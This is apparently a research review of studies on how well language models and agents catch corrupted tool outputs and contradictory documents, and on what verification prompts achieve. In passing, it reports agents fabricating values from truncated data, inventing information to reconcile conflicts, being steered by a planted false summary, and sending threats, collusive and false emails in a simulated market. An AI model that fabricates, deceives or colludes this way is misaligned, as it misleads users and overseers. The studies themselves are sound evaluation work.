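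A later experiment supports the idea that computing an answer is harder for a model than comparing answers. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) tested a model called Jev on menus of candidate answers, some of which lacked the right one. On simple arithmetic, Jev chose the right answer 99% of the time when the menu contained it, but correctly rejected only 7% of the menus that did not. In a further test, the experimenters supplied the correct result, so Jev only had to match it against the menu. Accuracy on arithmetic problems with no right answer on the menu rose from 27% to 99%.

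Not all recent models have this weakness. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open-weight model, made no errors on the arithmetic menus when it could reason first, whether or not the menus included the right answer. But its accuracy on the problems where the right answer was missing fell to 79% when the prompt asked for a joint verification instead of a choice from a menu.

### What makes an error easy to spot

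Sun and colleagues examined how six features of the error and the equation related to how often models rejected altered results. Numerical distance from the true answer mattered less than string distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to restore the true answer. The two measures are only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.49. Changing 123 to 119 alters the value by 4 and takes two edits, while changing it to −123 alters the value by 246 and takes one. Sun and colleagues see this as evidence that the models had memorised strings of digits rather than doing arithmetic.

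However, string distance cannot be the whole explanation, because a flipped sign is a single edit and yet GPT-4 and Gemini detected it most easily. GPT-3.5 and Command-R were best at detecting shifted magnitudes, and Command-R+ was best at detecting a wrong last digit. Most models detected a wrong last digit more often than a wrong digit elsewhere, as people do when they check a sum in their heads.

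All five models also rejected far fewer wrong results when the true answer was above one million. Large numbers in an equation do not always make it harder, since (1,000 − 998) × 2 is easier than 10 × 11 × 12. Models were also better at spotting errors in equations they could solve. This difference was greater for the smaller models, which missed many errors in equations they could not solve.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a possible mechanism for such surface checking in four models with between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. They gave the models short word problems that added two single-digit numbers, each with a worked solution, and had the models complete a statement on whether the solution was valid. Each solution gave the answer twice, in an equation and in the final sentence. All four models could compute every sum. When only one of the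 two answers was wrong, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", the models judged between about 60% and 99% of cases correctly. When both gave the same wrong answer, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only about 12% correctly.

The reason was that some components in the middle layers of each network compared the digits of the two stated numbers before the correct sum took shape in higher layers. The check therefore tested whether the solution was internally consistent, so consistent errors passed. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the activity of a late layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B into an early one, the model became much better at detecting these errors. The study covers only small models and very simple sums, but it shows that a model that can compute the correct answer won't necessarily use it to check a stated one.

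Obvious errors are still easier to catch for newer models, as the results of Yang and colleagues on flipped signs and large errors showed.

Many wrong outputs have no such visible fault. In an example from *When Tools Silently Lie*, a user asks which store had the highest revenue. The tool returns Store A with $450,000, but that revenue belongs to Store B. The amount has the right sign, size and last digit, so a model could detect the error only by checking the source table.

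### Errors made by a robot's own tools

Planted arithmetic errors are an easy case because sums follow exact rules. Sun and colleagues also tested models on naturally occurring errors in ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot does household tasks. The robot used two tools: a planner that suggested the next action and an object detector that listed what was in view. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw the robot's camera image, its task and progress, and one tool output. They had to reject an action if it would fail, such as moving forward into an obstacle, and a list of objects only if its mistakes mattered for the task.

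Sun and colleagues scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises missed cases and false positives. On the planner's 490 outputs, the best scores were 60 for GPT-4o and 65 for Gemini. On the detector's 214 outputs, they were 69 and 67. Without step-by-step reasoning, the disclaimer, a general warning, barely changed GPT-4o's planner score, which went from 43 to 42. Adding reasoning raised the score to 57. Gemini's score rose from 49 to 63 when it was given a checklist of common failures to look for in the image, such as an object out of reach or a surface already occupied.

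The models were worse at judging whether the robot could move forward than whether it could pick something up. Moving forward depends only on the space ahead, whereas picking something up also depends on which objects are in view. The models could often recognize that the detector had made a mistake, but not whether the mistake mattered. They rejected many outputs with harmless mistakes, and their accuracy was lowest when the detector had made no mistakes. Some of the planner's failures were impossible to predict from the image. For example, placing an object could fail in the simulator even when the surface visibly had room for it.

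A newer test on mostly real robots found a bias in the other direction. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well vision-language models could judge whether 2,197 attempts by robots to handle objects had succeeded. The attempts came from 14 public sources, and 75% of the failures had occurred naturally. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to predict success. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general-purpose model. Together, the two tests show that models can be biased in either direction. They don't show that models have become less suspicious since 2024, because models judged a tool's report in the earlier test and the outcome of an attempt in *FailBench*.

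### Recent tests with tool outputs

The best results come from *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a system in which one language model simulates tools and another judges their outputs. The judge sees the tool's specification, the call and the output. The paper reports that the judge was right in 680 of 698 cases (97%). In one case, the simulated tool accepted a call with a start date later than its end date, and the judge correctly said that the tool should have returned an error.

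That figure is less impressive than it looks. In 498 of the cases, the simulated tool only had to reproduce known data, and about 98% of its outputs were correct. A judge that accepted all of them would have been right about 98% of the time, slightly more often than the real judge, which made 15 errors. Castellani and colleagues describe nine of these as overly strict rejections. The judge made only three errors on the other 200 cases, which are better evidence because they included calls paired with deliberately wrong outputs. But Castellani and colleagues had refined the judge on handmade examples until it reliably caught each type of error. It also had the specification, which many of the wrong outputs plainly contradicted.

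Models can also be too quick to reject a tool's answer in favor of their own. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) used a language model to audit more than 32,000 cases of models solving math problems with tools. Between 40% and 60% of the cases with a wrong final answer contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool output, and the model sided with its own reasoning in over half of those conflicts. A model that rightly overrules a faulty tool tends to reach the correct answer, and these figures cover only wrong answers, so they don't show that models usually distrust tools too much.

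## Can models find contradictions between retrieved documents when asked to look?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt. The model then answers from both the passages and its memory. The passages often disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites an earlier finding that retrieval returned contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question was unambiguous.

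A model can notice that two documents disagree without knowing which one is right, but a single wrong document may show no sign of its error. Models find many contradictions when a prompt tells them to look, and mention far fewer when it doesn't. They do worse when there are many documents or when they have to combine several statements to see the conflict.

### Models as context validators

Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested whether a model could act as a "context validator" that checks a set of retrieved documents for contradictions. They took documents from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need more than one document to answer, and used Claude 3 Sonnet to write three types of contradiction.

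- **Self-contradiction.** One document contains two conflicting statements. Claude picked a sentence, rewrote it to say the opposite and continued it into a paragraph, which the experimenters added to the same document.
- **Pair contradiction.** Claude wrote a conflicting passage in the same way, but the experimenters inserted it elsewhere in the set, so that two documents disagreed.
- **Conditional contradiction.** Two documents are compatible until a third rules out their both being true. For example, one document states that a family always spends winter holidays in the tropics and another that the family skis every winter. A third adds that they take only one holiday a year, always in winter.

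The finished test had 1,867 sets of documents, of which 700 contained no contradiction. The three tasks were to say whether the documents conflicted (yes or no), name the type of contradiction, and list the documents involved. Each model was given a plain prompt and one that also told it to think step by step. The table gives percentages for the yes-or-no task. The last two columns come from repeated runs.

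| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | All contradictions found | Pair contradictions found | Self-contradictions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Plain | 53.9 | 29.6 | 56.7 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Step by step | 71.0 | 56.6 | 83.1 | 45.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Plain | 39.5 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Step by step | 57.8 | 34.4 | 64.0 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain | 67.9 | 53.5 | 89.0 | 33.3 |
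| Llama 3.3 70B | Step by step | 49.7 | 19.8 | 48.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 38.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Step by step | 48.2 | 30.1 | 39.3 | 22.5 |

A model that always answered yes would have been right 62.5% of the time, because that share of the sets contained a contradiction. Only two of the eight combinations did better. Their errors were mostly missed contradictions, though. Claude 3 Sonnet, thinking step by step, raised a false alarm on only about 5% of the clean sets, as calculated from its accuracy and recall. Step-by-step reasoning helped both Claude models but made Llama 3.3 70B miss many contradictions it had found without it.

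Self-contradictions were the hardest type to detect, although some were obvious. In one document, a sentence states that a basketball player entered his league's all-time top five scorers on a certain day, and the next sentence denies it. Gokul and colleagues infer that models are better at comparing documents than at checking one document against itself. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, because it asked whether "the documents" contained conflicting information, which a model could take to mean conflicts between documents.

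Judging from the overall figures, the two best combinations found about 45% of the conditional contradictions. This rate is hard to interpret because people also struggled to see these contradictions. Two annotators marked only 17 of 40 conditional contradictions as contradictory, compared with 84 of 100 self- and pair contradictions. In one of the paper's examples, the first two documents have the same text, so a third could not make them incompatible. That may be a misprint, but some of the models' answers that were counted as misses were probably reasonable.

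The other two tasks were harder still. The best model named the type of contradiction correctly in 40.1% of cases. Always answering "self-contradiction" would have scored about 42%, if the task used every contradictory set. When models had to list the documents involved, Gokul and colleagues measured how much each list overlapped with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The best score was 0.73 when the prompt gave the type of contradiction and 0.62 when it did not. So a model that correctly reports a contradiction may still be unable to locate it.

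These scores are out of date, since all four models are from 2024 and none was a reasoning model. A small test in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) shows how much reasoning models can differ from non-reasoning models. It gave models contradictory statements about the positions of objects on an invented map, and let them either work out a position or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o pointed out the inconsistency in 15.0% of 380 cases, while the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 98.95% and 58.4%, respectively.

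### Why the search gets harder

Checking every pair in a set of n documents for contradictions takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 190 for 20 documents and 4,950 for 100. Finding contradictions that appear only when three documents are read together takes n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 comparisons, or 1,140 and 161,700 for the same set sizes. Gokul and colleagues considered a separate model call for each pair too slow and expensive, so they put the whole set in one prompt. The model then has to find the right pair in a single reading. It also has to compare statements, which far outnumber documents. Twenty documents with ten statements each contain 19,900 pairs of statements.

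An agent has fewer pairs of statements to compare when it is answering a specific question than when it is told to look for contradictions in general. If it only needs the date of a shipwreck, for example, it can ignore every pair that doesn't bear on the date.

Even with only two texts, a contradiction can be hard to see if it takes several steps of reasoning. *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) contains 1,080 pairs of texts built from a database of facts. According to the first text in one pair, the municipality of Novo Jardim is in the Brazilian state of Tocantins. According to the second, Tocantins borders the state of Mato Grosso, and Novo Jardim is in Mato Grosso. No sentence in the second text denies the first, so a reader has to combine two facts and assume that a municipality lies in only one state.

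Five models from 2023 and 2024 identified a conflict in 64.5% of these pairs on average, and located every conflicting part in 40.5%. GPT-4o-mini did best, at 83.6% and 55.0%. Conflicts that took several steps to work out were harder than direct ones, and scores were lower on longer texts. Prompting the model to search in stages worked better than asking a yes-or-no question. But every pair contained a conflict, so the test did not measure how often models report conflicts that aren't there. Lee and colleagues saw signs that Llama 3.1 70B over-reported conflicts, while o1 tended to answer that there was no conflict in ambiguous cases.

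### Searching the OpenAI Model Spec

A much stronger model also did badly when it had to search a long document in one go. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistencies in the OpenAI Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. They defined an inconsistency as a realistic situation in which two rules of equal authority apply and no response can satisfy both.

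In one confirmed case, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", which a program will read automatically. One rule requires the model to do such tasks without comment, while another requires it to point out false premises. Each rule makes sense alone, and the two are in different parts of the document.

The document contains 405 rules, or 81,810 pairs. Rules with higher authority override those with lower authority, so only the 27,589 pairs at the same level matter. VeriSpec, Xie and colleagues' system, sorts the rules by topic into 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. The median group has 16 rules and therefore only 120 pairs. Claude Opus 5 then reads one group at a time, along with the examples and exceptions needed to interpret it. It may report an inconsistency only if it describes a concrete situation, shows that no response would satisfy both rules, and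 explains why the surrounding text does not resolve the conflict.

Xie and colleagues compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods. All used Claude Opus 5 and had five attempts. Two reviewers then judged each reported inconsistency.

| What the model read | Had to justify each report in this way? | Reported | Confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, in one prompt | No | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
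| Whole document, as a coding agent | No | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| Text of one section at a time | Yes | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Rules grouped by section | Yes | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| Rules grouped by topic | No | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| Rules grouped by topic (VeriSpec) | Yes | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

Simply asking the model or the agent produced 25 reports and no confirmed inconsistency. Often the model or agent noticed an apparent conflict between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. Grouping the rules by topic brought the relevant pairs together, and requiring a justification removed most of the false alarms. The two methods that followed the document's sections cost more than VeriSpec but found one inconsistency each, so spending alone doesn't explain the difference.

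The numbers are small, so the gap between three and five confirmed cases could be chance. Nobody knows how many inconsistencies the document contains, so the share that VeriSpec missed is unknown. Eight of its 13 reports failed the review.

### Answering and looking, with the same passages

The effect of an instruction is clearest when models read the same contradictory passages with and without it. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) used contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged. For example, one passage puts the number of monks who know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse at three, and another puts it at two.

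Five models answered questions about 48 such cases under three prompts. The first was a plain question, the second added a hint that the context might contain contradictory information, and the third asked directly whether the passages contained conflicting information that could lead to different answers. Hou and colleagues also removed the contradictions from the passages and asked the direct question about the edited versions. The table gives the percentage of responses that human graders marked correct.

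| Model | Plain question | With hint | Direct question | Direct question, no contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1 | 20.8 | 35.4 | 66.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.2 | 14.6 | 4.2 | 83.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.2 | 22.9 | 76.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.4 | 43.8 | 77.1 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4 | 6.3 | 10.4 | 89.6 | 43.8 |

GPT-4's score rose from 6.3% to 89.6%, but the two figures measure different things. Under the first two prompts, a response counted as correct only if it gave both answers, presented them as conflicting and favoured neither. A response that noted the conflict but chose a side was only "partially correct". The last column also shows that some of the success came from a tendency to answer yes. GPT-4 labelled fewer than half of the clean cases as clean, and often made up a reason why the passages conflicted. Llama 2 70B reported a conflict almost regardless of which passages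 it was given.

Gokul and colleagues found the opposite bias, with models missing many contradictions and raising few false alarms. A likely reason is that Hou and colleagues gave models just two passages and named the question on which the passages might differ, whereas the models Gokul and colleagues tested had to search a whole set of documents for any conflict.

Conflicts that required reasoning were harder to detect under every helpful prompt. For example, one passage about the sinking of the Lusitania gives the number of survivors, while another says only that 1,959 people were aboard and 1,195 died. A reader has to subtract to see that the passages disagree. When asked directly, Llama 3 70B recognised 93.3% of explicit conflicts and 47.1% of implicit ones like this.

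These models are also outdated. Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) ran the best paired test of newer models in *Consensus or Conflict?*. They wrote questions about climate and health on which real sources disagree, such as how many degrees of warming greenhouse gases have caused, with an average of 5.6 passages per question. Eight models answered with a default prompt and with one that also told them to identify any conflicts. The table shows the percentage of conflicting answer pairs that the models' responses presented as conflicting.

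| Model | Default prompt | Told to look for conflicts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 65.4 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.7 | 62.2 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.5 | 70.9 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 70.7 | 24.7 |
| o3 | 67.8 | 84.4 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8 | 79.7 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.6 | 64.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.3 | 59.3 | 9.0 |

On average, models reported 53% of the conflicts by default and 70% when told to look. The last four models in the table, all reasoning models from 2025, also reported more conflicts with the instruction. Both columns here use the same measure, so the gain is a fairer estimate of the instruction's effect than the increase in the GPT-4 scores.

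The instruction helped least when a question had some answers that conflicted and others that did not. There, the average rose only from 46.0% to 53.3%, which is within the margin of error. For most models, the instruction slightly lowered the share of reported conflicts that were real, though that share was still at least 77%. On questions without conflicts, it lowered answer quality by up to 5.5 points. Nachshoni and colleagues did not report how often the models invented a conflict on those questions.

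In 42% of the faulty answers under the default prompt, the model gave one of the conflicting answers and left out the other. In 17%, it merged the two into something more general, for example by averaging two numbers, and in 13% it made up information that reconciled them. A user who read only the model's answer could not tell that the sources disagreed.

Models are less likely to mention a contradiction when the texts are long and the answer must be short. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) hid two conflicting statements in texts of about 1,000 or 25,000 words and asked models to answer with only a name. With the shorter texts, models almost always gave one name and did not mention the alternative. They mentioned somewhat more of the conflicts when allowed a longer answer, but still left most unmentioned.

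Models behave similarly when their instructions conflict. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models told to adopt two incompatible personas acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked about it, but in only 22% of ordinary answers. *ConInstruct* (2025) also found that six models detected conflicting instructions well when asked but usually did not mention them otherwise. Models' failure to mention conflicts therefore cannot be due only to a failure to recognise them.

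### Research agents that must find the documents themselves

In all of these tests, the contradictory passages were already in the prompt. An agent that does its own searching may stop before it finds the second passage. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with 100 research tasks, such as finding the supplier that held a valid safety certificate and delivered every March shipment on time. Two separate chains of records led to the right answer, but no single record stated it. In the altered version, the experimenters added one plausible summary that stated a wrong answer outright.

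Four models solved 82% to 96% of the tasks without the summary, but their solve rates fell by 66 to 88 percentage points when it was present. The experimenters then varied the instructions and evidence given to GPT-5.4, which had solved 81 tasks without the summary.

| Condition, with the false summary present | Tasks solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 12 |
| Told to verify retrieved evidence | 28 |
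| Told to check summaries against records (two versions) | 67 and 64 |
| One chain of records replaced by a report stating the right answer | 63 |
| All records supplied in the prompt, no searching | 91 |

The general instruction recovered 16 of the 69 lost tasks. The more specific ones recovered over 50, but they told the agent which kind of document to distrust, which someone writing a prompt for real use will rarely know in advance. GPT-5.4 solved 91 tasks when it had all the records, so it could usually reconcile the evidence it was given.

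*DRNOISE* separates failing to find the evidence from failing to use it with a simple formula:

d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

Here d is the probability that the agent gives the false answer, and r is the probability that it finds evidence against that answer before it stops searching. The agent gives the false answer with probability δ₀ if it hasn't found such evidence and δ₁ if it has. When GPT-5.4 was given all the records, which sets r to 1, it gave the false answer in 8% of tasks.

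An agent that always uses contrary evidence correctly can still often give false answers if it stops searching too early. Suppose it needs m more searches to refute a false claim, and before each one it has probability s of stopping and accepting the claim. It then gives the false answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)^m, which is about 66% for three searches and a 30% chance of stopping before each.

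The search records partly support this account. GPT-5.4 made fewer searches per task with the false summary present than without it (4.5 versus 7.1), and retrieved a complete chain of records in fewer tasks (16 versus 45). But it still retrieved at least one true record in every task. In two of the three runs that the experimenters examined closely, it gave the false answer after reading evidence that explicitly refuted that answer.

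## How much does an instruction to check help in the middle of a task?

In most experiments, telling an agent to check its tools while it works helps only a little. Prompts to compare or verify tool outputs lowered the average adoption rate by about 4 to 10 percentage points. A one-line reminder to check every result had no measurable effect, and a request for honesty did not help with truncated data. A small study from October 2026 found a much larger effect when agents were made to review their work after submitting an answer. They then solved every problem in which a tool had returned corrupted output.

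### Compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six of their models, adding one at a time to the standing instructions for search, the sub-agent and the code executor. The wording varied slightly with the tool.

- Compare: identify the claim or value on which the answer depends, compare the tool output with prior knowledge and the task's constraints, and base the answer on that comparison. For calculations, the agent also had to consider any result it could derive itself.
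- Verify: if the tool output conflicts with prior knowledge or the task's constraints, make one "substantively different" check that looks for independent counterevidence. Repeating the original call didn't count.
- Disclose: if important evidence is inconsistent, tell the user what the competing claims are, what supports each, and which one the answer uses and why.

The table shows percentages averaged over the six models. "Accuracy" is measured with correct tool outputs, and "adoption" with plausible corrupted ones.

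| Instruction | Search: adoption | Sub-agent: adoption | Code: adoption | Search: accuracy | Sub-agent: accuracy | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 39.0 | 40.2 | 94.2 | 68.1 | 99.8 |
| Compare | 67.6 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 90.9 | 63.7 | 100.0 |
| Verify | 70.0 | 35.2 | 30.4 | 94.2 | 69.9 | 99.9 |
| Disclose | 72.0 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 93.3 | 66.4 | 99.9 |

All three instructions made agents less likely to repeat false search answers, but even with the most effective one, agents repeated more than two thirds of the false answers they saw. Yang and colleagues recommend the verify instruction because it barely reduced accuracy.

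The search figures slightly overstate the gains because the questions on which agents saw the false answer differed between prompts. GPT-5.4 mini's adoption rate appears to fall from 72.0% to 56.1% with the compare instruction, but on the 316 questions where it saw the false answer under both prompts, the rate fell only from 70.2% to 67.1%. Most of the apparent improvement came from 85 other questions, where it saw the false answer only under the compare instruction and adopted it 13 times. On questions where agents saw the false answer under both prompts, the compare instruction reduced adoption in search by an average of 5.3 points and the verify instruction by 4.0.

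In search, the loss of accuracy under the instruction to compare came from a single model. With correct search results, Qwen3-30B fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models averaged about 95% with and without the instruction. With corrupted results, Qwen3-30B received the false answer on only 204 of the 418 questions (49%), compared with about 90% of runs under the plain prompt. The instruction may have led it to answer from memory without searching. The loss of accuracy with the sub-agent was more widespread and was largest for summaries of novels, where accuracy fell from 60.0% to 49.5%.

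Models also responded differently to the same instruction. With the code executor, the instruction to compare cut GPT-5.4 mini's adoption rate from 48.8% to 23.7%, while the instruction to verify cut it only to 41.3%. The order was reversed for GPT-5.4 nano, a smaller model in the same family, where verifying cut the rate from 60.4% to 31.3% and comparing cut it only to 53.3%. The instruction to disclose raised the rate at which Muse Glimmer repeated a sub-agent's false claims from 49.9% to 61.5%. Because of this variation, an instruction's average effect over six models is a poor guide to its effect on another model.

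Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about checking. The instruction applies only after the agent notices a conflict, so it can't help an agent that misses one. The extra check was also unlikely to find better evidence, because a second call to the same tool returned corrupted content again. Agents that rejected a false output probably relied on their own memory or arithmetic. The instruction might help more when only one source is wrong and the agent can consult another.

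The adoption rate measures only part of what the disclose instruction was meant to achieve. In search and code, the graders took the agent's answer from its final answer line, so an agent that explained the conflict to the user but still put the false value on that line counted as having adopted it.

### A sceptical prompt

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) tested a general sceptical prompt on HotpotQA questions while corrupting 30%, 50% or 70% of the tool outputs. It scored answers by F1, which here reflects how closely an answer's wording matches the correct one. The prompt raised a Qwen model's score by 4.9, 2.9 and 5.7 points at the three corruption rates, and a Llama model's by 3.2, 4.6 and 1.4. These gains are about as modest as those Yang and colleagues found, even though some of the tool outputs here were still correct. They also didn't grow steadily with the corruption rate, though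 one might expect them to if the prompt had taught the models to pick out the bad outputs.

### A reminder after every call

Kraishan added one line to the standing instructions, asking the agent to "briefly check whether the result is what you expected" after every tool call. Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, one with extended reasoning and one without, completed 480 trials with this line and 480 without it.

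The instruction to check seems to have had little effect of any kind. Agents detected 60.6% of silent errors without it and 59.6% with it. Across all faults, the detection rate rose by 0.6 points for the version without extended reasoning and 2.5 points for the version with extended reasoning, and neither change was statistically significant. False alarms, recovery and repeated calls did not change either. If the instruction had simply made agents more suspicious, false alarms should have increased, as they did with the 2024 disclaimer in the smaller models that Sun and colleagues tested.

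The result is less certain for silent errors than for faults in general. Each half of the comparison included only 96 trials with a silent error, so the margin of error on the difference is roughly 14 points either way, even before accounting for repeated tasks. The comparison could therefore have missed a moderate benefit. Kraishan describes the result as a test of one prompt on two models, not a conclusion about prompting in general.

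### A request for honesty

Kaynar and colleagues added a clause telling agents to report unavailable data and never to fabricate a value they had not obtained from a tool. The clause did not tell agents what to check.

With the instruction to check, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs with a fault, while correct answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 44.9%. The agents mostly replaced false values with admissions of failure, which rose from 37.1% to about 41%. The instruction helped most when the tool had explicitly reported an error. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the operating system denied permission to read a file, and from 13% to 7% when a tool required a login.

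With truncated data, fabrication went from 38% to 40% when an instruction not to fabricate was added. Kaynar and colleagues explain that this instruction can't help an agent that hasn't noticed its data is incomplete. Such an agent may even be following the instruction as it understands it. The agent that reported $32,000 in revenue got every figure in its sum from a tool, and only its claim that the sum covered all rows was unsupported.

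### A required second look

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared a check that the surrounding program forced on the agent with checks that the agent could choose to make. The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 problems in algebra, calculus, number theory and arithmetic. Both models had mathematical tools and were told to use them instead of working by hand.

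In half of the trials, a hidden layer of software altered the result of one tool call. It might change a number, leave out one solution of an equation or alter a symbolic expression. All other calls in the trial worked normally. Each model attempted every problem with and without corruption under four policies:

- No check. The agent worked as usual and submitted its answer.
- A required second look. After the agent submitted an answer, the program held it back and told the agent to "check whether your reasoning, tool use, and final answer are correct". The agent could flag a suspicious result and recompute it, and then had to submit again.
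- An optional fresh reviewer. The agent could ask a new copy of the model to check a result. The reviewer saw the problem and the claimed result, but not the agent's reasoning.
- An optional structural check. The agent could call a tool that tested a result by a different operation, for example by substituting the proposed roots back into an equation.

The agent received a corrupted result in 221 of the 248 trials meant to include one. In the other 27, the agent never called the affected tool. One of the 221 trials ended without a formal submission, which left 220 to grade.

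| Policy | Claude Haiku 4.5, correct | Claude Sonnet 5, correct |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 81.5% (22 of 27) |
| Required second look | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 80.0% (20 of 25) |
| Optional structural check | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 84.6% (22 of 26) |

Without corruption or a check, both models answered every graded problem correctly. Corruption therefore lowered Haiku's accuracy by 27.6 points and Sonnet's by 18.5. The required second look restored all of the lost accuracy, while the optional checks restored little or none.

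The statistical evidence is stronger for Haiku than for Sonnet. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi used a test that considers only the problems on which two policies gave different results. Haiku had eight such problems, and the required second look did better on all eight. If each policy were equally likely to do better on each problem, a result this one-sided would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.0078. Sonnet had five such problems, and the second look did better on all five, which gives 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. With only five problems, no result could have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

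The second look also caused few false alarms. Each model flagged a correct tool output in one of 31 clean trials, and neither lost accuracy as a result.

In one of the logged problems, the model had to find the remainder when 84 × 86 + 16 is divided by 19. The total is 7,240 and the remainder is 1, but the altered tool gave 0. Sonnet submitted 0 under all four policies. When the program prompted it to look again, it worked out that 19 × 381 is 7,239, flagged the tool's result, reran the calculation and submitted 1. With the fresh reviewer available, it wrote down 7,240 correctly but stated that the remainder was 0 and never called the reviewer. Haiku got all four problems of this type right only after the required second look. These four problems account for half of its eight errors in the condition without a check.

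### How often agents checked

To see why the optional checks did so poorly, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi read the transcripts and recorded whether the agent had made any check at all. They counted repeating the calculation, trying another method and calling the verifier. The chance of a correct answer then splits into two parts:

Pr(correct) = Pr(check) × Pr(correct | check) + Pr(no check) × Pr(correct | no check)

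With the optional fresh reviewer, agents checked in 37 of 54 trials and answered all 37 correctly. In the 17 trials without a check, they answered 6 correctly. Putting these figures into the formula gives

0.685 × 1.00 + 0.315 × 0.353 ≈ 0.80

which matches the overall share, 43 of 54. For the optional structural check, the calculation is 0.745 × 0.951 + 0.255 × 0.429 ≈ 0.82. With the required second look, agents checked in 50 of 55 trials and were right in all 55.

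Agents' checks almost always succeeded, so the policies differed mainly in how often agents checked. If agents with the fresh reviewer had checked in 90.9% of trials, as they did with the required second look, and their accuracy with and without a check had stayed the same, their overall accuracy would have been about 94% (0.909 × 1.00 + 0.091 × 0.353).

That projection is probably too optimistic, because agents chose when to check and may have done so mostly when the error was easy to see. The 17 unchecked trials could include harder errors that a check would also have missed. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi make this point too, and treat the link between checking and accuracy as a correlation.

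Agents also made most of these checks without using the verifier they were offered. They called the fresh reviewer in only 7 of the 54 trials, so in at least 30 of the 37 trials with a check, they checked some other way. They called the structural checker in 19 of 55 trials. In one trial with the structural checker available, Haiku worked out an integral by hand, saw that the tool's result didn't match and rejected it without calling the checker. Agents may make such spontaneous checks just as often when they have no verifier, which would explain why offering one improved accuracy so little.

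Another study gives weaker evidence that agents don't always use the means of checking they have. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a year-long simulation. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, a label that covers threats, collusion, manipulation and false statements of fact. False statements were the most common type, and some were about payments that the agent could have checked in its own banking ledger. But the agents were competing for profit, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception, so some of the false statements may have been deliberate. More checking would not have prevented those.

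### What a forced second pass leaves open

The perfect scores after the second look are limited evidence, because the problems were easy enough for the models to solve without tools. One was to find the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3. An agent that doubts a stock level or a search result can't work out the correct answer itself.

The corruption also disappeared after one call, so any later call gave a correct result. Of the 55 graded trials with corruption and a required second look, agents repeated the identical call in 11, made a different call in 39 and made no further call in 5. The 11 repeats would have returned the right value whether or not the agent suspected anything. If all 11 trials would have ended in a wrong answer without a clean retry, accuracy would have been 44 of 55, or 80%, the same as with the optional reviewer. That is the worst case, and the clean retries probably had a smaller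 effect.

Another problem is that the study compared a forced second look with optional tools. The second look differed from the other policies in at least three ways: the agent couldn't skip it, it came after a complete answer, and it gave the agent another attempt. No condition forced agents to use the fresh reviewer, or gave them a second attempt without asking for a check.

*When Tools Silently Lie* describes a design that separates the effect of an instruction to check from the effect of a second attempt. In the first condition, an agent solves the task once. In the second, another run starts from the same question without seeing the first answer, and the system keeps the second answer. The difference between these conditions measures the effect of a second attempt. The third condition also gives both runs instructions to verify, including a request for a fresh tool call, so comparing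 it with the second shows what the instructions add.

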